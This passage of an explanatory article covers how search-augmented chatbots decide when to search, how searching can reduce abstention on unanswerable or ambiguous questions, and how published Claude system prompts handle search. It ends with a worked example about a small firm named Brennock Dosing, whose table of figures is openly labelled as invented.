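More surprisingly, GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the best choice would have, yet scored no higher than with search off, so it must often have searched for the wrong entities. This matters because searching can also make a description worse. The best choice beats no search by 9 points, so the descriptions that search improved raised the average over all 500 by 9 points. Always searching beats no search by only 1 point, so the descriptions that search made worse must have lowered the average by 8. For Mistral, the same calculation gives a gain of 18 points and a loss of 5. Search can help less and do more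 harm when a model already describes most entities well.

Some of the 94 is luck, because taking the better of two attempts raises the score even if search makes no difference. The entities were presumably better known than a twelve-person firm, given that GPT-5.5 scored 85 without searching. For very obscure names, the gains from searching should be larger and the losses smaller.

Models' decisions about when to search partly reflect what they don't know. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. *Search Wisely* (2025) examined two earlier models on questions that take several steps to answer. Many of their searches were for things they could have answered from memory, but when they skipped a search, R1-Searcher produced wrong information 63% of the time and Search-R1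 did so 34% of the time.

Wu and colleagues improved these decisions without retraining the models by training a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help. When the classifier made the decision, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 72% of the entities instead of 30%, and its score rose from 72 to 76, the same as if it had always searched. Mistral's score rose from 70 to 79.

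### When the search finds the wrong thing

Searching more improves accuracy overall, but it can make a model less likely to respond that it has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. When the models could search a copy of Wikipedia, they answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without search.

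On the unanswerable questions, correct abstention fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. These figures are averages of the nine models' published scores; the paper gives the first as 54.7%. Nearly two-thirds of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Across the other eight, correct abstention still fell, but by only about 2.5 points on average.

One group of questions resembles the problem of namesakes. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, so the model should ask which one the user means, or at least avoid committing to one. Models did this 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. A question about "Brennock" is ambiguous in the same way, and if a search returns several pages about whisky, the chatbot can easily answer about whisky when the user meant something else.

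Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more readily when the retrieved text indicated that there was no answer. This rarely helps with questions about small firms. A web page may explain that nobody knows who will win a future World Cup, but no page explains that Brennock Dosing has never published its founding date, so the chatbot has to infer this from the missing date. More searching doesn't necessarily help. As the researchers let o4-mini search more times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, while its correct abstentions kept declining.

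### Instructions about when to search

Developers can write rules that partly determine when a model searches the web. Most keep these rules private. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic is the only major laboratory that publishes the standing instructions for its chat products. The known rules for Claude show how much such rules can vary.

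In May 2025, Willison quoted leaked search instructions for Claude 4. They told the model to answer from its own knowledge when information was stable, to search when it was recent or changing quickly, and in doubtful cases to answer and offer to search. The decision to search therefore depended on how fast the facts change, not on whether the model recognised the name. A small firm may make the same pumps for thirty years, so the rules gave Claude little reason to look up Brennock Dosing.

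The published April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 are better suited to obscure names. If a tool such as search could supply missing information, Claude should use it before asking the user. This helps only if the model detects that information is missing.

An unofficial copy, Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, contains a stricter rule, apparently written for Opus 4.8. It requires the model to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident the model is. Because the rule doesn't rely on the model's sense of what it knows, it would also cover names the model wrongly thinks it recognises. However, it also leads to many needless searches, some of which will make good answers worse.

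Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German page for its September instructions, covers chats without search. If Claude has no real basis for a name or fact, it should say that it doesn't know instead of guessing. If it is unsure of something it recalls, it should say so and suggest turning on web search. The instructions have no specific rule for companies or products that the model doesn't recognise, but under these general rules a good reply about Brennock Dosing would say that Claude doesn't recognise the name and might also suggest a search.

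The instructions for chats with search may contain one, but they aren't public. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company publishes one version of the instructions for each current model, used in some chats with search turned off. Willison (2026) questioned Fable 5.1 about its instructions in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, and it described separate blocks of text, including guidance on web search, that are added when a feature is on. A model's account of its own instructions isn't fully reliable, but this one fits what Anthropic states.

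### Does stored knowledge still matter?

How much a chatbot's weights hold may seem unimportant if it can look up any firm, and the gains in accuracy support this view. With search, Grok 4 Fast's score on the news questions rose from 24% to 83%. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B with search answered 64.2% of the answerable questions correctly, more than any of the nine models did without it, including some many times its size.

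Jackson and colleagues, who created AA-Omniscience, argue that a model needs stored knowledge to search well. In their announcement, they give the example of a question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results. They add that a model with a poor sense of what it knows will call tools when it doesn't need them and ignore them when it does.

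They illustrate the argument with a chat example but don't measure how often such failures occur. The results from Xie and colleagues allow a rough check. Leaving out Hermes3-3B, search narrowed the gap between the best and worst models on answerable questions from 19 points to 9. The remaining gap may reflect stored knowledge, but stronger models may also just be better at writing queries and reading the results.

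How much knowledge a model needs also depends on the question. "What does Brennock Dosing make?" includes the firm's name, so a model can search for it even with no stored information about the firm. "Who could supply a metering pump for a small dairy?" doesn't include the name, so the firm will appear in the answer only if a general search finds it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has limited knowledge but a low hallucination rate, may be well suited to working with tools. When a question names an obscure firm, reliably detecting gaps in stored knowledge may matter more than storing many facts.

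Search also works less well for some names than for others. The pages about a Slovenian manufacturer may all be in Slovenian, and a chatbot that searches in English may miss them. Telling it which language to use solves only part of the problem. In *CocoonBench* (2026), a test of search in several languages, prompts that designated a language helped models get further, but also led them into a wrong-language route 12 to 13 percentage points more often than Chinese or English prompts did.

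A model may be unable to search because it runs on a device without a connection or because the developer left search out to save money. Confidentiality may also prevent staff in healthcare and law from sending a client's or supplier's name to an outside search engine, and Jung and Gonen point out that fabrication is especially risky in these fields. Without search, the reply depends on the model's weights and how readily it declines to answer, so the results for rare and invented names apply in full.

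### Brennock Dosing, with search on

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same chatbot what Brennock Dosing makes. The firm's home page has a slogan, an address and a list of part numbers, and a second page describes its pumps. A trade directory lists the firm under dairy equipment at the same address. The distillery has hundreds of pages of reviews and shop listings. The figures in the table are invented.

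| What happens | Chats | Right | "No information" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't search | 200 | 0 | 120 | 80 |
| It searches for "Brennock" and finds only the distillery | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| It finds the firm's pages but mixes in facts about the distillery | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| It identifies the firm but reads only the home page | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| It identifies the firm and reads the page about pumps | 580 | 580 | 0 | 0 |
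| Total | 1,000 | 580 | 210 | 210 |

The 210 people who read "no information" got that reply for three different reasons. For 120 of them, the model's weights produced nothing and the chatbot didn't search the web. For 40, it searched and found only the distillery. For the other 50, it found the right firm but not the fact they wanted. A more careful chatbot would have replied to these 50 with an attribute abstention: "Brennock Dosing is a firm in Cumbria, but its home page doesn't describe its products."

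The directory entry helps at the third step. Its address matches the one on the firm's website, so the chatbot can conclude that both pages describe the same business and that a distillery at another address is a different one. If the firm has moved and the directory still shows its old address, the chatbot could conclude that the two pages describe different firms.

Users can fix some of these failures. If they asked the chatbot to search in the 200 chats where it didn't, and those chats went as well as the other 800, the number of right answers would rise from 580 to 725. Adding "in Cumbria" and putting the full name in quotation marks should reduce confusion with the distillery. Asking the chatbot to open the firm's product page avoids relying on the uninformative home page. The owner can also help by stating on the home page, in one plain sentence, that Brennock Dosing makes metering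 pumps for small dairies.
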